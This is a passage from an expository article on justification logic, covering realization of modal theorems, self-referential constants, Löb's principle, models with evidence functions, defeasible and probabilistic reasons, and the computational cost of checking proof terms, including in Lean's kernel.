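Terms can grow quickly because they repeat a part each time the derivation uses it. In Kuznets's sum-free construction, for instance, t₀ is !x and each tₖ₊₁ is (c·tₖ)·tₖ, where c is a reason for A→(B→(A∧B)). The number of copies of !x doubles at each step, so t₁₀ contains 1,024 of them.

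Brezhnev and Kuznets (2006), in *Making knowledge explicit*, showed that Artemov's original algorithm can produce terms exponentially long in the size of the S4 derivation. They changed the algorithm so that the length is at most quadratic. This bound applies to cut-free derivations, and removing cuts can make a derivation exponentially longer.

The algorithm doesn't always produce the shortest term. The obvious result for □A→□A is x:A→x:A, but applying the box rule to A⇒A gives x:A→[((c₂·c₁)·c₁)·x]:A, where (c₂·c₁)·c₁ is the reason for A→A constructed earlier.

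### Constants that mention themselves

Some theorems of S4 have only circular realizations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the circle with a version of G. E. Moore's paradox. "It will rain, but I don't know that it will" can be true, but nobody can know it. With R for "it will rain", S4 has the theorem ¬□(R∧¬□R). Suppose that x is a reason for the paradoxical sentence. A constant c for the axiom (A∧B)→A then makes c·x a reason for R, and this is the reason that the sentence has to deny. The explicit derivation runs:

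1. c:((R∧¬[c·x]:R)→R) (constant specification)
2. x:(R∧¬[c·x]:R)→[c·x]:R (from 1, law of application)
3. x:(R∧¬[c·x]:R)→¬[c·x]:R (from t:F→F)
4. ¬x:(R∧¬[c·x]:R) (from 2 and 3)

In line 1, c justifies a formula that contains c. The algorithm can create such a circle when it replaces a placeholder inside an axiom with a term that contains that axiom's constant.

Choosing terms more cleverly doesn't always avoid self-reference. Kuznets (2009), in *Self-Referential Justifications in Epistemic Logic*, proves that the closely related theorem ¬□¬(P→□P) can't be realized unless some constant justifies an axiom that mentions that constant. Any realization has the form ¬t:¬(P→t′:P). If no constant is self-referential in this way, then for each choice of t and t′, Kuznets constructs a model with a single situation, in which P is true, t supports ¬(P→t′:P), and t′ does not support P. The proposed realization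 is false in that situation.

The same is true of the modal logic T, and a similar theorem holds for K4. In K, one can avoid self-reference by assigning levels to constants and variables so that each constant has a higher level than everything mentioned in the axioms it justifies.

In Peano arithmetic with the standard coding, a proof can't prove something about itself, because the code of a proof is always larger than any number mentioned in what it proves. But a schematic constant is closer to a template. As Kuznets points out, a proof of F→F works for every F, including one that mentions this very proof. Someone tracing a derivation therefore can't unpack such a constant c completely, because writing out the instance that c justifies brings in c again.

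### Löb's principle and other hard cases

Provability logic, GL, is the modal logic in which □F means that F is provable in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. Its characteristic axiom is Löb's principle:

□(□F→F)→□F

If the system proves "if F is provable, then F", it proves F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case where F is ⊥ to show that the principle has no acceptable explicit version for reasons that guarantee truth. Such a version would have the form

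x:(s:⊥→⊥)→t:⊥

The formula s:⊥→⊥ is an instance of t:F→F, so some constant c justifies it. Substituting c for x makes the "if" part true, and t would then be a reason for a falsehood. Löb's principle depends on the difference between "there is a proof" and a particular proof, and replacing every box with a term removes that difference.

Two of the three boxes can become explicit. Systems that combine GL with LP have a term l(x) for which x:(□F→F)→l(x):F holds, which leaves only the box inside the assumption.

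GL does have a justification counterpart if one gives up the law t:F→F. Daniyar Shamkanov found one in 2016, and Fitting found another soon afterwards. Fitting's version of Löb's principle is

t:(u:F₁→F₂)→[gl(t)]:F₃

where gl is a new operation. The formulas F₁, F₂ and F₃ must become the same modal formula when their terms are erased, but they may contain different terms. Without t:F→F, s:⊥→⊥ is no longer an axiom, so the argument above fails. Fitting calls the axiom scheme "very peculiar", and no semantics for the logic was known at the time. It answers the narrower question of whether terms can replace all the boxes of GL, but those terms can't be proofs that guarantee their conclusions.

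Realization is also limited in mixed systems such as S4LP, which has both terms and a box, with the law t:F→□F. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuznets showed in 2010 that S4LP has no normal realization, so one can't always replace its remaining boxes while keeping the inputs as separate variables. Realization was still an open problem in 2024 for common knowledge, where everyone knows F, everyone knows that everyone knows F, and so on without end. In *A realization theorem for the modal logic of transitive closure K+*, Shamkanov (2024) proved a normal realization theorem for a logic of chains of arbitrarily many steps, using derivations that can have infinitely long branches.

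### Reasons for what is possible

Recent work extends realization to intuitionistic modal logic. Modal logicians write ◇A for "A is possible". In classical logic this is the same as ¬□¬A, so terms for boxes are enough. Intuitionistic negation is weaker, so ◇ needs terms of its own. *Justification Logic for Intuitionistic Modal Logic (Extended Technical Report)* (Marin and Padhiar, 2025) uses terms called satisfiers for ◇, which Kuznets, Marin and Straßburger had introduced for a weaker logic. If μ is a satisfier, μ:A means roughly that μ is a model in which A holds.

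Reasons and satisfiers combine by the law

s:(A→B)→(μ:A→[s⋆μ]:B)

If s is a reason for A→B and A holds in μ, then s⋆μ is a satisfier for B. Satisfiers also have a counterpart of sum. With these operations, the modal theorem ◇(A→B)→(□A→◇B) becomes

μ:(A→B)→(s:A→[(t·s)⋆μ]:B)

where t is a reason for A→((A→B)→B). Marin and Padhiar prove the realization theorem for the intuitionistic counterparts of K, T, K4 and S4. Their algorithm uses a cut-free calculus in which sequents can contain other sequents. In 2026 *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* added a semantic proof for the counterpart of K.

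### One theorem, two recovered reasons

Recall F, "today is Sunday", and H, "today is a public holiday", from the pharmacy example. Suppose that someone knows F from the calendar, x, and H from a radio announcement, u, and concludes F∨H. The modal theorem □F∧□H→□(F∨H) covers the case, and it has at least two realizations:

(x:F∧u:H)→[a·x]:(F∨H)

(x:F∧u:H)→[b·u]:(F∨H)

The algorithm gives a·x if the cut-free derivation starts from F⇒F∨H and b·u if it starts from H⇒F∨H, and both are correct. The person may have relied on the radio alone, but the modal theorem does not record that, and whoever runs the algorithm chooses the derivation. Likewise, a correct reason given afterwards for a language model's answer need not be the one that produced it.

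Even a complete record of the person's modal derivation doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will recover their reasons. If the person proved a lemma and then used it, the derivation contains a cut. The algorithm needs a derivation without cuts, so the recovered term may justify the conclusion without using the lemma.

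## Does a well-formed reason make its conclusion true?

Suppose that the calendar in the pharmacy example is last year's and today is actually Monday. The term y·(a·x) is still a reason for "the pharmacy is closed", but the pharmacy is open. If this Monday is also a public holiday, the pharmacy is closed and the conclusion is true, but only by luck. In both cases, the term is the same as it would be on a real Sunday with a correct calendar. The laws of combination guarantee that the term's steps are correct, but not that its conclusion is true or that it is a good reason.

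The holiday case resembles one that Edmund Gettier used in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In Gettier's case, as Egré, Marty and Renne (2014) describe it in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, Smith has persuasive evidence for a false statement p and infers "p or q", where q happens to be true.

### Worlds and admissible evidence

Fitting's models keep Hintikka's condition, truth in every situation that the person can't rule out, and add one about evidence. A Fitting model has a set of situations, called worlds, and an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that the person considers possible there. It also specifies which atomic statements are true in which worlds. The new part is the evidence function E. For each term t and formula F, E(t,F) is the set of worlds in which t is admissible evidence for F. Then t:F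 is true in a world if

- F is true in every world accessible from it, and
- the world belongs to E(t,F).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares admissible evidence to testimony that a court lets the jury hear. The testimony is relevant, but the jury has yet to decide what it proves. So t:F can be false either because F is not believable or because t is not relevant to F.

The evidence function has to respect the operations on terms. Below, ∩ means "the worlds in both", ∪ means "the worlds in either", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

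| Operation | Closure condition |
|---|---|
| Application | E(s,F→G) ∩ E(t,F) ⊆ E(s·t,G) |
| Sum | E(s,F) ∪ E(t,F) ⊆ E(s+t,F) |
| Proof checker (J4 and LP) | E(t,F) ⊆ E(!t,t:F) |

If the constant specification contains c:A, then E(c,A) must contain every world. In J4 and LP, accessibility must be transitive, and evidence admissible in a world must stay admissible in every world accessible from it.

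In modular models, a reason is a set of formulas. In each world, a term t denotes such a set, t*, and t:F is true exactly when F is in t*. For application, if s* contains F→G and t* contains F, then (s·t)* must contain G. In the clinic example, if y* contains A→B and x* contains A, then (y·x)* must contain B.

This truth condition doesn't mention other worlds, so t could support F even where F is not believable. A principle called "justification yields belief" in *Explicit non-normal modal logic* (Rohani and Studer, 2021) rules this out. Modular models that satisfy it are essentially Fitting models, according to *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov, 2017). Artemov adds that single-world models are enough for completeness, meaning that every formula true in all of them is provable. The richer models are used to represent situations more naturally.

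### When a reason guarantees truth

In both kinds of model, x:F can be true in a world where F is false. Someone who trusts last year's calendar considers only worlds where today is Sunday, and the actual world isn't one of them. The factivity axiom, t:F→F, excludes such cases. In Fitting models, it corresponds to requiring every world to be accessible from itself.

Factivity holds for mathematical proofs, since a correct proof of F from true axioms guarantees that F is true, but it fails for testimony, sensor readings and most everyday beliefs. With factivity, x:A implies that the freezer was too warm, even if the thermometer that produced the log was broken. JT and LP, which include factivity as an axiom, therefore suit only reasons whose reliability someone has already established.

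Egré and colleagues make factivity depend on an extra assumption. In their logic a reason r is also a formula, read "r is an adequate reason", and the law is

r:F→(r→F)

If a reason r supports a statement F and r is adequate, then F is true. The converse doesn't hold, because a reason can support only true statements and still be inadequate. The term "adequate" is deliberately left undefined, so that others can explain it by reliability or in some other way.

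### When one reason supports both sides

Let c be a logbook with contradictory entries, so that c:p and c:¬p. (Here c is a variable and not a constant.) In JT and LP, factivity gives both p and ¬p, so the two assertions can't both be true. In J they can. But since ¬p abbreviates p→⊥, the law of application yields

c:(p→⊥)→(c:p→[c·c]:⊥)

The logbook c, applied to itself, gives c·c, which is a reason for the falsehood ⊥. If e is a constant for the axiom scheme ⊥→G, then e·(c·c) is a reason for G, so the person has a reason for every statement. These reasons don't guarantee that the statements are true, because J lacks factivity.

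In modal logic, □p and □¬p together also imply □G for every G. Unlike □G, the term e·(c·c) shows that the contradiction came from the logbook.

One remedy is the axiom ¬t:⊥, which says that no reason supports a contradiction. It rules out contradictory premises but doesn't require premises to be true. Egré and colleagues put the restriction on belief instead. Their agent can have a reason that supports both p and ¬p but can't consistently believe that reason is adequate. The agent also can't consistently believe that two reasons are both adequate if one supports p and the other supports ¬p.

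In a Fitting model, c:p and c:¬p are both true only in a world from which no world is accessible, since no world makes both p and ¬p true. In a modular model without "justification yields belief", the set c* can contain both p and ¬p without restricting which worlds are accessible.

### The red barn, line by line

The driver among the fake barns poses a problem about closure, as philosophers call the principle that the distribution axiom expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its version of the story from a 2005 essay in which Fred Dretske argued against the principle. Write B for "the object in front of me is a barn" and R for "it is red". None of the fakes are red, so the driver knows B∧R. But the barn-like look alone doesn't amount to knowledge of B, because a fake would look the same. With □ for belief, the story becomes:

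1. □B (belief, but not knowledge)
2. □(B∧R) (knowledge)
3. □((B∧R)→B) (knowledge of a logical axiom)

By the distribution axiom, lines 2 and 3 imply □B, which is line 1, so two pieces of knowledge seem to imply something that isn't knowledge.

As before, let u be the barn-like look, v the red-barn look and d a constant for the axiom:

1. u:B (belief, but not knowledge)
2. v:(B∧R) (knowledge)
3. d:((B∧R)→B) (knowledge)
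4. d:((B∧R)→B)→(v:(B∧R)→[d·v]:B) (law of application)
5. v:(B∧R)→[d·v]:B (from 4 and 3)
6. [d·v]:B (from 5 and 2)

Line 6 is a different formula from line 1. Closure requires only that [d·v]:B be knowledge, so u:B can remain a mere belief.

The bracketed words "knowledge" and "belief" come from the story, not from the derivation. Artemov builds them into the model by adding two sets of terms. The first contains the reasons that the person accepts, and the second contains the reasons that produce knowledge, all of which must be factive. Both sets contain every constant and are closed under application. A person believes F if an accepted reason supports it, and knows F if a reason in both sets supports it. If v produces knowledge, then so does d·v. But the model doesn't explain why v belongs in the second set and u doesn't. Someone has to know how the neighbourhood's fake barns are painted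 to explain that.

### Would two modal operators be enough?

A critic could use one operator for knowledge and another for belief, and so distinguish the two conclusions without any terms. Artemov, Fitting and Thomas Studer concede this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Justification Logic*, but object that it separates the conclusions by labelling one "belief" and the other "knowledge", when they really differ in the reasons they rest on. They add that someone with many unrelated reasons would need many operators, plus laws connecting them, and would end up with justification logic in another notation.

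For the barn example alone, this is mostly an argument about which notation shows the structure better. Artemov concedes that two operators can reproduce the analysis of such simple examples and offers a harder one from Bertrand Russell. In 1912, a man is convinced that the surname of Britain's late Prime Minister starts with "B". He is right, because the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman, but the man thinks it was Mr Balfour. B now stands for the statement about the name, w for the man's wrong reason, and r for the right reason, which he ignores.

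With J for justified belief and K for knowledge, the formulas B, JB and ¬KB describe the case. They are consistent and give the right verdict, but they would equally describe a case in which nobody had the right reason, because they don't mention r. Adding a third operator E, "some knowledge-producing reason supports it", accounts for r but doesn't make knowledge definable as JB∧EB. Here w makes JB true and r makes EB true, but the man doesn't know B, because knowledge requires a single reason with both properties. Modal operators can record that he lacks knowledge, but a definition of this kind can't derive it from the reasons.

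Artemov's mathematical version is a sum done badly. Someone "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct.

### Equivalent statements, different reasons

In 1975 the philosopher Max Cresswell gave the name "hyperintensional" to contexts that don't respect logical equivalence. The box can't distinguish two formulas that are true in exactly the same worlds, but a reason can support one without supporting the other, as with 0=0 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Artemov gives a small model in which x* contains only F, so x:F is true and x:(F∧F) is false, even though F and F∧F are equivalent.

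Rohani and Studer show why this matters for obligations. "You ought to drive" and "you ought to drive or to drive and drink" don't seem to mean the same thing. But ordinary modal logic treats the two obligations as equivalent, because A is logically equivalent to A∨(A∧B). In justification logic, a reason for the first isn't automatically a reason for the second.

The equivalence can still be used, but this requires an extra application, which is recorded in the term. A reasoner who accepts every axiom therefore has some reason for the second obligation too. Some philosophers remove constants from the specification to block such unwanted obligations, but Rohani and Studer point out that this destroys internalization. Their own logic has proof terms, which obey the laws of LP, and for each proof term λ, a term e(λ) for obligations. The reason e(λ) carries over from F to G only if λ proves both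 F→G and G→F.

A logic can include reasons without being hyperintensional. In the basic logic of Egré and colleagues, a reason for F is also a reason for everything that follows logically from F. They show that this no longer holds when the law of application replaces their closure law. Under the law of application, if r supports both F→G and F, then r·r supports G, but r itself need not.

### Reasons that give way to other reasons

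In the systems so far, new premises never cancel an old conclusion. Everyday reasons aren't like that. Pandžić (2022), in *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, adds default rules to the factive logic JT. A default rule has this form:

If t:F is in the evidence base, and [u·t]:G is consistent with it, add [u·t]:G.

The term looks like the result of applying u to t, but the evidence base doesn't contain u:(F→G), which the law of application requires. Pandžić calls this missing assumption the warrant.

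The example, from the philosopher John Pollock, concerns a table that looks red. Three facts are certain: the table looks red (R), the room has red lighting (L), and the table was white when it left the factory (W). Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the reasons for them, and let T be "the table is red". There are three default rules:

| From | Add | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| x₁:R | [u₁·x₁]:T | supports "the table is red" |
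| x₂:L | [u₂·x₂]:¬[u₁:(R→T)] | undercuts the first reason |
| x₃:W | [u₃·x₃]:¬T | rebuts the first reason |

The rebutting reason supports the opposite conclusion. The undercutting reason attacks the step from "looks red" to "is red" and gives no ground for thinking the table is another colour.

The procedure first collects conclusions in every possible order. The first and third rules block each other, because factivity would turn their conclusions into T and ¬T, while the second fits with either. The procedure then looks for a set of conclusions that withstands all the attacks. The only such set here contains the undercutting reason and "the table is not red". Without the red lighting, there would be one acceptable set for each colour and nothing to decide between them.

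Undercutting depends on the structure of terms, because Pandžić's definition checks every part of a term, so the attack on u₁ also defeats any longer reason that contains u₁. Defeat also undermines the law of sum. Adding the news about the lighting weakens the case that the table is red, whereas adding a second encyclopedia volume to the first never weakens the case for F.

### Reasons that hold with some probability

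A reason can also be weak even when nothing counts against it. *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic* (Kokkinis, 2018) studies the logic PJ, which adds an operator P≥s to the basic logic J. The formula P≥s(t:F) means that t is a reason for F with probability at least s.

A model assigns probabilities to sets of worlds, and in each world the terms denote sets of formulas. P≥s(t:F) is true exactly when the worlds in which t:F is true have a total probability of at least s. In Kokkinis's example, someone hears F from an unreliable friend and reads it in a reliable newspaper. Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds, and the friend's word is a reason for F in three of them and the newspaper in nine. Then the probability that the friend's word is a reason for F is 0.3, and for the newspaper it is 0.9, although plain J would treat both simply as reasons for F.

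The law of application holds in every world, so it has probability 1, but the premises may hold in different worlds. If each of the three premises in the clinic example has probability 0.9, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.3, so z·(y·x) is a reason for C with probability at least 0.7. With ten such premises the guaranteed minimum is zero, even though every step is correct. These are probabilities that a term is a reason for a statement. The statement itself may be less probable, because J doesn't assume factivity.

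### Withdrawing a premise

Pandžić's default rules can't defeat the facts from which they start. If a premise itself turns out to be wrong, someone has to remove it. Suppose that the freezer's temperature log, x, belonged to a different freezer. The clinic withdraws x:A, and the terms show which conclusions depended on it:

| Term | Reason for | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| y·x | B (the vaccine has spoiled) | no longer derivable |
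| z·(y·x) | C (today's appointments are off) | no longer derivable |
| (c₂·(c₁·z))·y | A→C | unaffected |
| w (the receptionist's call) | C | unaffected |
| z·(y·x)+w | C | still derivable, because of w |

Nothing here shows that C is false, and the receptionist's call still supports it. The clinic couldn't tell from □C alone whether to reconsider C.

"No longer derivable" is weaker than "false", because the laws specify only the minimum that a compound term must support. Artemov illustrates the gap with a reason 0 that supports nothing. Some models obey all the laws and still let 0·0 support everything. Artemov calls a model sharp if s·t supports only what modus ponens yields from s and t. In a sharp model, if x supports nothing, then no term built from x by application supports anything.

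The question is harder to answer when a reason supports several statements. In the variant where the log also shows an open freezer door, which also spoils the vaccine, y·x remains a reason for B even after the clinic withdraws A. This problem does not arise if each reason supports at most one statement, a property that Artemov calls injectivity. *On the sharpness and the injective property of basic justification models* (2017) gives a decidable logic for models that are both sharp and injective. In such models, one can judge a reason without asking which statement it is meant to support.

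Discarding every term that contains x can also go too far. Suppose w is a reason for C, the log x is a reason for A, and c₁ is a reason for the axiom C→(A→C). Then (c₁·w)·x is also a reason for C. This term is discarded because it contains x, even though w alone is enough to support C. Before giving up a conclusion, one therefore has to look for other terms that support it.

Withdrawing a premise can also test whether a reason guarantees its conclusion. In Russell's example, r:B and r:B→B imply B, which trivially implies w:B→B, so the wrong reason, w, appears to guarantee its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy removes r:B from the premises, keeps w:B and r:B→B, and constructs a single-world model where both are true but B is false. Without the right reason, r, the man's belief about Balfour does not guarantee that his conclusion about the Prime Minister's name is true.

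## What does a single combination step cost?

After withdrawing a premise, the clinic has to recheck its remaining reasons, one application at a time. The work this takes depends on what "one application" means. It can mean forming the term s·t, checking a step whose formulas are written down, applying everything s supports to everything t supports, or working out formulas that were not recorded.

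| Task | Cost of one step |
|---|---|
| Forming s·t from stored terms | constant with pointers, linear if the program copies text |
| Checking a step with written formulas | one comparison, linear in the length of the "if" part |
| Applying one set of formulas to another | one lookup per implication |
| Reconstructing formulas that nobody wrote down | one unification |

"Linear" means the time grows in proportion to the length of the input, and "constant" means it doesn't depend on the length.

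### Forming the term

Buss and Kuznets measure a term by counting its letters and operation signs, so the size of s·t is the size of s plus the size of t plus one. A program that stores terms as text has to copy both s and t to form s·t, which takes time proportional to their combined length. A program that stores terms as trees creates one node containing the memory addresses of s and t, which takes the same time however large the terms are.

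Pointers save the most when a term repeats a part. The term t₁₀ from Kuznets's sum-free construction contains 1,024 copies of !x and has 5,117 symbols when written out. With pointers it needs 23 nodes: two dots for each of the ten levels, and one node each for c, x and !x.

Programs that check large libraries of proofs need to share the parts of each application instead of copying them. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own proof checkers, a checker that copies the parts will use massive amounts of memory on any nontrivial library. The guide also recommends storing a hash, a short number computed from a node's contents, with every node. The hash of an application comes from the stored hashes of its two parts, so it adds only a fixed amount of work. If two terms have different hashes, they must be different, so the checker can skip the full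 comparison.

A program can form any term this cheaply, even a useless one such as x·a in the pharmacy example.

### Checking a written step

Suppose a derivation contains the lines s:(F→G) and t:F, and the next line is [s·t]:G. The checker compares the formula before the arrow in the first line with the formula after t, symbol by symbol. It doesn't have to read G, because the new line can point to the G in F→G. If the new line contains a second copy of G instead, the checker also has to compare the two copies.

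A checker can also store each formula only once. Before creating a formula, it looks in a table for an identical one to reuse. Equal formulas then have the same address, so comparing two formulas takes one operation, however long they are.

### Applying one set to another

In modular models, where reasons are sets of formulas, one application can have several conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes application as using modus ponens once on each implication in the left set whose antecedent is in the right set.

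Each implication has only one "then" part, so m implications give at most m conclusions, no matter how large the right set is. The time depends on how the program searches. With 1,000 implications on the left and 1,000 formulas on the right, comparing every pair takes a million comparisons, but storing the right set in a hash table reduces this to about 1,000 lookups.

The method works only for finite sets. A schematic constant such as c₁ supports X→(Y→X) for all formulas X and Y. No program can list these infinitely many instances, so a program has to work with the pattern instead.

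### Reconstructing a step

Unification finds the most general way of filling in two patterns so that they become the same formula. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, use it to rebuild a derivation from its outline. If s has the pattern X→Y and t has the pattern Z, they unify X with Z and apply the resulting substitution to Y. The two patterns must first have no letters in common, since an X in one is unrelated to an X in the other.

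Take c₂·c₁, with these patterns:

c₂: (X→(Y→Z))→((X→Y)→(X→Z))

c₁: U→(V→U)

The program has to unify X→(Y→Z) with U→(V→U):

1. Both are implications, so their "if" parts must match, and so must their "then" parts. The "if" parts give X = U.
2. The "then" parts, Y→Z and V→U, are again implications. They give Y = V and Z = U.
3. Applying these equations to (X→Y)→(X→Z) gives (U→V)→(U→U).

So c₂·c₁ supports every formula of the form (U→V)→(U→U). To apply it to another copy of c₁, which supports P→(Q→P), we match U→V with that pattern, so U is P and V is Q→P. The resulting term (c₂·c₁)·c₁, which earlier served as a reason for A→A, therefore supports every formula of the form P→P. Buss and Kuznets prove that it supports nothing else if each constant justifies only one axiom scheme. More generally, they show that under this condition a term without variables or sums supports either no formulas or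 exactly those that fit one pattern.

Q no longer appears in the result. In the earlier derivation of A→A, the fourth line was A→(A→A), so Q was A. But A→(B→A) would also have worked in that line, and the term would have been the same. Reconstruction therefore produces a correct derivation and shows how much freedom its author had, but not which formula the author chose.

Unification can also fail. Write i for (c₂·c₁)·c₁ and consider (c₂·i)·i. By the same procedure, c₂·i has the pattern

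((Y→Z)→Y)→((Y→Z)→Z)

Applying c₂·i to i requires unifying (Y→Z)→Y with R→R. R must then be both Y→Z and Y, so Y must be the same formula as Y→Z. This is impossible because no finite formula is a proper part of itself. So (c₂·i)·i supports no formula, although it looks much like terms that do.

Sums make the step take more computation. The term c₁+c∧, where c∧ justifies X→(Y→X∧Y), has two patterns. Applying c₂ to it takes two unifications and yields both (U→V)→(U→U) and (U→V)→(U→U∧V). So one implication can have several conclusions if it is a pattern, but not if it is a written formula. These possibilities multiply over a whole term, where checking becomes NP-complete, but that is separate from how much computation one unification takes.

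Artemov and Kuznets cite a 1983 unification algorithm by Corbin and Bidoit, which improves on J. A. Robinson's original method. With this algorithm, all the unifications in a derivation together take at most quadratic time in the total size of its formulas. The bound holds when the program stores the formulas as shared graphs, in which several pointers may lead to the same node.

### Twenty steps and a million letters

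A small example shows why the bound needs shared graphs. Let

e = (c₂·c∧)·((c₂·c₁)·c₁)

Unifying the "if" part of c₂ with the pattern of c∧ gives c₂·c∧ the pattern (U→V)→(U→U∧V). The right-hand part of e supports P→P, so U and V must be the same formula. Therefore e supports X→X∧X for every X.

Now start with a premise x:p and apply e repeatedly. The term e·x is a reason for p∧p, e·(e·x) is a reason for (p∧p)∧(p∧p), and every further application doubles the formula:

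| Applications of e | Copies of p | Symbols when written out | Nodes when shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 21 |

The table counts ∧ as one symbol and leaves out parentheses. After twenty applications, the term has 201 symbols, while the formula it supports has over two million. In the shared graph, each application adds one node for ∧, and both of its pointers lead to the previous formula.

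A person can write the shared version on paper by naming each formula, so that P₁ is p∧p, P₂ is P₁∧P₁, and so on up to P₂₀. This takes twenty short lines and is far easier to follow than the full text.

A program can lose the advantage by comparing the same nodes repeatedly. Suppose two people have built P₂₀ separately, each as a graph with 21 nodes. A program that follows both pointers at every node will make over two million visits before it establishes that the graphs match. If it remembers which pairs of nodes it has already compared, it only has to compare 21 pairs.

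### Storing more or computing more

Consider a derivation with n application steps, short premises and no sums, in which each constant justifies only one axiom scheme and no formula is more specific than necessary.

| What someone stores | Storage | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The term alone | proportional to n | at most about n² |
| The term and all formulas, written out | can be exponential in n | linear in the length of the stored text |
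| The term and all formulas, shared | proportional to n | a fixed amount per step |

Written formulas make each step easy to check, but someone has to store and read them. In the example, the premise and the twenty conclusions alone come to 4,194,281 symbols. Storing only the term saves this space, but the checker then has to do unification. Shared formulas avoid most of this trade-off, as long as everyone who handles the derivation uses software that preserves the sharing.

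Sharing parts of the term can bring the cost back. In the clinic example, (c₂·(c₁·z))·y chained two implications into one. Chain e with itself in this way, then chain the result with itself, and so on:

d₀ = e

dₖ₊₁ = (c₂·(c₁·dₖ))·dₖ

Each level adds three nodes to the shared term and doubles the number of times it uses e. With pointers, d₂₀ has 67 nodes, but it uses e 1,048,576 times. The "then" part of its pattern therefore contains that many occurrences of ∧ nested inside one another, and even a shared graph needs a separate node for each level of nesting. The two copies of dₖ are a single node in the term but support different formulas, so the bound of about n² applies when n counts every use of a step, including repeated uses of the same stored part.

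The term can also hold more or less information. Artemov and Kuznets compare records that contain only the number of steps, records that also contain the tree of steps, and records that name the axiom scheme at each leaf of the tree. Without those names, anyone reconstructing the derivation has to guess which scheme belongs at each leaf. The term e has five leaves, so a logic with ten axiom schemes allows 100,000 ways of labelling them. Recording the names removes the guessing, so the derivation can be reconstructed directly from the leaves to the conclusion.

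Achilleos (2015), in *NEXP-completeness and Universal Hardness Results for Justification Logic*, uses the same method for logics with several agents, putting axioms or premises at the leaves and unifying down to the root. In these logics, one agent can accept another's reasons. The term t is the same before and after the second agent adopts it, so the term omits this kind of step too.

### When equal types look different

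Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted part of the program, checks every step. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean terms form a version of the lambda calculus in which types are also terms. By the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof's type is the statement it proves.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second checker for Lean, written in Lean, and sets out Lean's typing rules. In the rule for application, f has the type ∀x:α.β, meaning f takes any x of type α and returns something of type β. If a has type α, then f applied to a has the type β with a in place of x. When β doesn't mention x, the rule has the same form as the law of application.

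When β mentions x, the checker has to substitute a for x instead of just pointing to the "then" part, as it could with F→G. The substitution takes time proportional to the size of β. Carneiro's checker postpones and groups similar substitutions when it opens a series of nested functions, because doing them one at a time would take quadratic time.

Matching the types takes more computation. Suppose f expects a list of 4 numbers and a is a list of 2+2 numbers. The two types are written differently, but Lean should accept f applied to a. A lecture by Carneiro (2025) gives an even simpler example, where one type is τ and the other is the identity function applied to τ. Under Lean's conversion rule, if a has type α, and α and β are equal by computation, then a also has type β. Lean's users call such types definitionally equal.

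The conversion rule leaves the term a unchanged, so Lean's proof terms record each application but not the computation that made its types fit. According to *Definitional equality*, a page for people who write Lean checkers, Lean needs no further input from the user to establish that two expressions are definitionally equal. This is convenient for the person writing the proof, but every checker has to repeat the computation.

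Justification logic avoids this extra work because it never equates two different terms, so a checker can compare formulas symbol by symbol even when they contain terms.

### What the computation can cost

In *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms*, Nguyễn (2023) determines how hard it is to decide whether two programs of the same type compute to the same final form. The programs are written in one of the simplest typed languages, which has a single basic type and function types built from it. Proof assistants solve a more general version of this problem when they test definitional equality.

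In a language whose types can contain programs, checking a single application can require deciding whether two programs are equal. Let P be a property of programs about which nothing is known, let f have type P(t)→Q, and let a have type P(u). Then f applied to a is well typed exactly when t and u are equal by computation.

Richard Statman showed in 1979 that no fixed stack of exponentials bounds the time this takes. An algorithm that runs in time 2ⁿ, or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or any such expression of fixed height, will fail on some inputs. A stack of five 2s is already a number with 19,729 digits. Nguyễn states the exact difficulty, which is completeness for the class TOWER, where the height of the stack may grow with the input.

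The algorithm Nguyễn presents shows where the tower comes from. In each round, it carries out all the function calls currently visible in the program. This lowers the greatest complexity of the types involved in such calls by at least one, so if that complexity starts at d, d rounds are enough. But one round can turn a program of size n into one of size up to 2ⁿ, and the next round starts from that larger program.

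Nguyễn notes that unification on shared graphs finds the types of these same programs in linear time. Matching types takes little computation even here, but running the programs takes an enormous amount.

Nguyễn's result concerns the worst case, and the programs that people put into types are usually easy to run. A checker also doesn't always have to compute the final form of both sides. Lean's kernel evaluates an expression only until its outermost part is visible, then determines how to continue. It stores whole numbers in compact form and multiplies them directly instead of counting up to the answer one by one, as the underlying definition does. Carneiro limits the new checker to 1,000 nested calls of its main functions, not counting calls that only move to a smaller part of an expression. This limit is enough for all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

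No algorithm can give the right answer in every case for Lean's full type theory. Carneiro gives a short example in which the equality test would run forever, although the expression is supposed to equal 1. Real kernels have timeouts and depth limits, so when one rejects an application, the step may be wrong or the check may have reached a limit.

On Lean's chat forum, van Doorn and Buzzard (2019) discussed whether this matters in practice. Van Doorn confirmed that the kernel rejects some valid proofs but called this "incredibly rare" and had never come across a case. Whoever writes the proof can always add information to help the kernel. For instance, the kernel may confirm that α equals β and that β equals γ, yet fail when it compares α with γ directly. Writing β into the proof makes the proof longer but lets the kernel check it through the two comparisons that succeed.

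## How hard is it to check a whole reason, or to find out whether one exists?

Buss and Kuznets prove that deciding whether a given term t is a reason for a given formula F can be NP-complete, even though a reason with n symbols has fewer than n steps and each step is quick to check. The extra work comes from choices that someone made while building the reason and that the term doesn't record.

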